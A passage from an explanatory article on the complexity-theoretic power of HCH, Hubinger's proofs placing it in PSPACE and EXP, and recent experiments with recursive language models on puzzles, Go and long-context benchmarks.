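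Even with unlimited depth, the cap on message length allows only a finite number N of possible questions, exponential in n. If the tree is finite, no chain in it contains the same question twice, so its height is less than N. By the agreement theorem, HCH_N then gives the right answer. A computer can list HCH_0's answers to all N questions, use that table to work out HCH_1's answers, and continue up to HCH_N. This takes about N² short computations, which is still exponential time. Building the tree could take far longer, since it may contain more than 2^N humans. Hubinger's second proof, below, shows that HCH can also solve every problem in EXP.

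These results match a 1981 theorem by Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer about alternating Turing machines, which can branch into several continuations at each step. At some steps the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at others only if all of them do. Such machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE with polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP with polynomial memory.

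Hugh can imitate an alternating machine by asking about each possible next state and combining the replies. Depth then corresponds to the machine's running time, and message length corresponds to its memory. An alternating machine can also imitate HCH by guessing the replies that Hugh gets, checking that they would lead him to the claimed answer, and branching to check each reply in the same way.

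The upper limits for polynomial and unlimited depth rely on the cap on message length. Without it, a Hugh with a question of 100 characters might ask one of 10,000, and his copy one of 100 million. Each works in time polynomial in the length of the question he received, but after d levels the question is 100^(2^d) characters long. At constant depth this is a polynomial in the original length, but if the depth grows with the original length, it outgrows any polynomial. With unlimited depth and no cap, Hugh can run any computer program, so HCH is not limited to EXP.

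### Are the steps real?

A theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 implies that P and EXP are different classes. So for any constant depth limit, there are problems that HCH can solve only with a deeper tree. PSPACE lies between P and EXP, so it must differ from at least one of them.

Neither difference follows from that theorem alone. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) says PSPACE is widely believed to be strictly smaller than EXP, which is weaker than a proof. A proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, would also separate P from PSPACE, because NP lies inside PSPACE. But in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow describes P versus NP as unsolved and doubts he will live to see a proof.

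### Hubinger's two proofs

In Hubinger's terms, a proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, Hugh has a polynomial-time strategy that makes any optimally trained model answer correctly. Hugh doesn't need to be able to check the answers himself. For imitation, a model is optimal if it satisfies J = F(J).

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that HCH accesses PSPACE using Christiano's strategy for long computations, in which each copy in a chain carries out one step. Here the copies run a Turing machine, and each message contains the machine's state and its whole tape. If the machine uses polynomial memory, its tape is short enough to fit in a message.

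The chain's depth equals the number of steps in the computation. A machine that counts through every setting of 100 binary tape cells takes at least 2^100 steps, so it needs a chain of at least 10^30 copies. The strategy with true and false variables solves the same class of problems at polynomial depth, because each Hugh asks two questions, while each Hugh in the chain asks only one.

Hubinger's later proof, also from 2020, raises the result to EXP. The tape of a machine that runs for exponential time may be too long for a message, so the copies never pass it on. This is the falling-counter strategy, in which copies ask for the machine's state and current symbol after i steps. A copy may also need the symbol j cells away from the machine's head after i steps. He asks for the state and symbol one step earlier, works out how the head moved, and asks for the same cell as measured from the head's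 old position. If the head has just left that cell, he reports the symbol the machine wrote there. (The published rule returns the old symbol in this case, but Hugh can work out the new one from the reply he already has.)

The numbers i and j still fit into a message. The depth is again the number of steps, but the questions branch, so the tree is far larger than the chain. For a machine that runs for 1,000 steps, the tree contains more than 10^300 humans. Together they ask only about a million different questions, though, so saving and reusing replies would remove nearly all of the work.

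Both proofs give lower bounds, showing that HCH can solve at least the problems in a class without ruling out harder ones. This is why Hubinger's first list could put HCH at PSPACE and the second proof could then place it in a higher class without any change to HCH. Another proof in the first post lets messages contain pointers to texts of any length. With these pointers, HCH can solve every decidable problem, meaning every problem that some computer program always answers correctly in finite time.

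The proofs also depend on Hugh's strategy being well-founded. The first proof treats an optimal model, which is a fixed point, as a recursive program. This is valid because the simulated machine always stops, so there is only one possible answer.

### Do results about ideal models apply to real ones?

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued from such results that the existing safety arguments for HCH and debate don't show that a trained system would be safe. Those arguments are about the ideal forms of the proposals, which would solve problems outside P. According to the commenter, no machine that people can build does this, so no real machine can match the ideal.

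Another commenter replied that the polynomial-time procedure is only a stand-in for a human. With the human put back, the first premise becomes "We can't build physical machines that solve problems that H cannot solve", which is much less plausible. Complexity classes also don't describe human limits well, because they describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, while people have fixed amounts of time and patience. A person can solve a small instance of an NP-complete logic puzzle but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

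This commenter still found results about the ideal case informative. Real reinforcement learning doesn't reach the optimum either, but the commenter trusts algorithms more when there is a proof that they would reach it under ideal conditions. Hubinger agreed that arguments about the ideal don't necessarily carry over to real models, and concluded that proposals need guarantees that also hold when models fall short of the ideal.

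The agreement theorem gives a limited guarantee of this kind. If a question's tree has height 2, two exact levels above the bottom are enough, so it doesn't matter that training stops long before the ideal. The objection is much stronger against a strategy that needs 10^30 levels. It also applies at any depth if the model imitates Hugh badly, because the theorem assumes that each level is exact.

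### Ten levels and general relativity

In complexity theory, cousin_it's ten-level tree is in P because its depth is constant. Christiano's rough guess was that the tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, and knowing that it is in P helps little in judging that guess.

The guess concerns an obstacle that the polynomial-time model leaves out. In the proofs, every copy already has suitable instructions, whereas the copies in cousin_it's tree would have to invent calculus and then explain enough of it in writing for a newcomer to use within a day. Pointers would let a copy pass on a thick notebook without reading it, but wouldn't help him understand it. When cousin_it asked how people at different levels would spend their days, Christiano didn't reply in the thread. Without an answer, the estimate is hard to assess, because it depends on whether learning a new field can be split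 into one-day pieces.

### A formal model for language models

A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, much as Hugh can read only a limited amount in a few days. Yang and colleagues study a model with two extra commands. "Call" pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a sub-question. "Return" closes the new context and passes its answer back to the paused one, without the reasoning. The paused contexts form a stack, which can be stored outside the model.

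The theorems separate the largest single context, called local space, from the total size of the stack. Let S be the limit on local space, with S at least the length of the question:

| Recursion | What the model can solve | With polynomial S |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least everything that takes time S, and nothing that takes much more than S² | P |
| Constant depth | Everything that takes memory S | PSPACE |
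| Unlimited depth | Everything that takes time exponential in S | EXP |

Yang and colleagues also prove matching upper limits. More elaborate systems, with several models and programs that manage their calls, can't do fundamentally better with the same local space and depth, provided the tools they call are not too powerful.

The middle row is consistent with the earlier result that HCH with constant depth stays in P, because Hugh's time is limited there, while here only the size of each context is. The proof uses tail recursion, in which each step ends when it calls the next instead of staying open until the final answer arrives. An exponentially long computation can then run by reusing a few small contexts. In HCH_n, every Hugh who relays an answer takes up a level, so Hubinger's chain of 10^30 copies needs a depth of 10^30, while tail recursion can do the same computation at constant depth.

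One of the two proofs for unlimited depth uses the theorem about alternating machines. The other, like Hubinger's second proof, turns the computation into recursive questions that each identify a time step and a tape position. The depth may again be exponential, and the amount of text can grow even faster if the model doesn't save replies.

A call that never returns has no value in this model. When procedures call one another, their result is the smallest solution of their rules, much like Kalmár's smallest set of winning chess positions. A question that only copies its own answer therefore gets no answer, whereas in HCH any answer would be consistent.

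### Testing recursive models on puzzles and Go

Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to solve logic puzzles by trying a value for one variable, calling itself on the rest, and trying the other value if that failed. It was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was only prompted, scored 88%, 64.8% and 51.4%. The small model had seen no hard puzzles in training, so its lead on them suggests it learned a method that carries over to harder puzzles. But it had trained on easier puzzles of the same kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of recursion.

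The second experiment is a fairer test. Three small models of the same size learned from the same set of exact searches of Go positions on a 4×4 board. The first wrote its whole search as a single text. The second used PENCIL, a method that keeps one text but erases finished reasoning, and the third used recursive calls.

| | Single text | PENCIL | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
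| Whole search correct, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Final verdict correct, usual lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Largest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The final verdicts are all nearly perfect because a model can often guess who wins without a valid search. Recursion has a much clearer advantage on the longer searches, though the recursive model still gets most of them wrong. In both experiments, the training data showed the model exactly how to split each problem. The Go experiment left out searches involving drawn positions. The results therefore support giving each sub-question its own context when a good way to split the problem is known, but they don't measure how performance changes with the depth limit.

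### Measurements at different depths

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) vary the depth limit directly. They store a long text in a programming environment, where a model writes code to inspect it and to call other models on parts of it. At depth 0, the model can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths the models it calls also have programming environments. In the GPT-5 tests, the top model is GPT-5 and the models below it are the smaller GPT-5-mini, whereas HCH uses identical copies.

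One of the four tests, OOLONG-Pairs, requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text. The table gives scores on this test and the average over all four:

| Depth limit | GPT-5, pairs | GPT-5, average | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 56.5 | 17.3 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 66.8 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 70.0 | 19.0 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 21.1 | 41.5 |

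GPT-5 gains most from the first level, and on the pairs test it keeps improving up to depth 3. Qwen3-Coder gains nothing on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute its decline at greater depths to errors in its code, which spread because the models it calls make the same errors. The pairs test has only 20 questions, so small differences on it mean little, but GPT-5's rise of 32 points is large.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of this work with two other models and found that a second level made the results worse. On a test that asks for one fact hidden in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 answered every question correctly by itself, but only 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one case, the system at depth 2 ignored the made-up "magic numbers" in the text and listed those of nuclear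 physics instead.

On the harder OOLONG test, DeepSeek scored 0% alone, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. The rise from zero overstates the benefit of recursion, because Wang found that the model alone had often worked out the answer but written it in the wrong format. The drop from depth 1 to depth 2 is fewer than two questions out of 20, and Wang ran each condition only once. Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% alone to 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2, so most of its drop came with the first level of recursion.

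*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) finds that recursion helps Qwen3-Coder but that GPT-5 does better without sub-calls in most cases, which is almost the reverse of the pattern in the table. So the effect of depth seems to depend on details of the setup as well as the model. All these tests used models from 2025, and newer models may handle deeper trees better.

Most of these models were not trained to delegate. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to work at every level of the tree. The model gets a reward for completing its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus for the share of its sub-tasks that succeed. Using the share instead of the number avoids rewarding it for creating extra sub-tasks.

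In one of their tests, the model must make an item from ingredients that it may have to make first, so the number of crafting stages measures the problem's depth. They trained the model with a recursion limit of 6 on items with four to six stages, then tested it with a limit of 12 on items with up to nine stages. It solved much harder tasks than those in training, delegating up to ten levels deep. This is good evidence that useful recursion can go well beyond one or two levels, at least when a recipe already shows how to divide the work.

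On less orderly tasks, a model can receive the bonus for sub-tasks that succeed but contribute little to the whole. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) addresses this by rewarding each delegation in a solved task according to how much of the work it covers, and giving no reward for delegations in failed tasks. This reward helps when sub-tasks depend on one another, but makes little difference when they are shallow and nearly independent.
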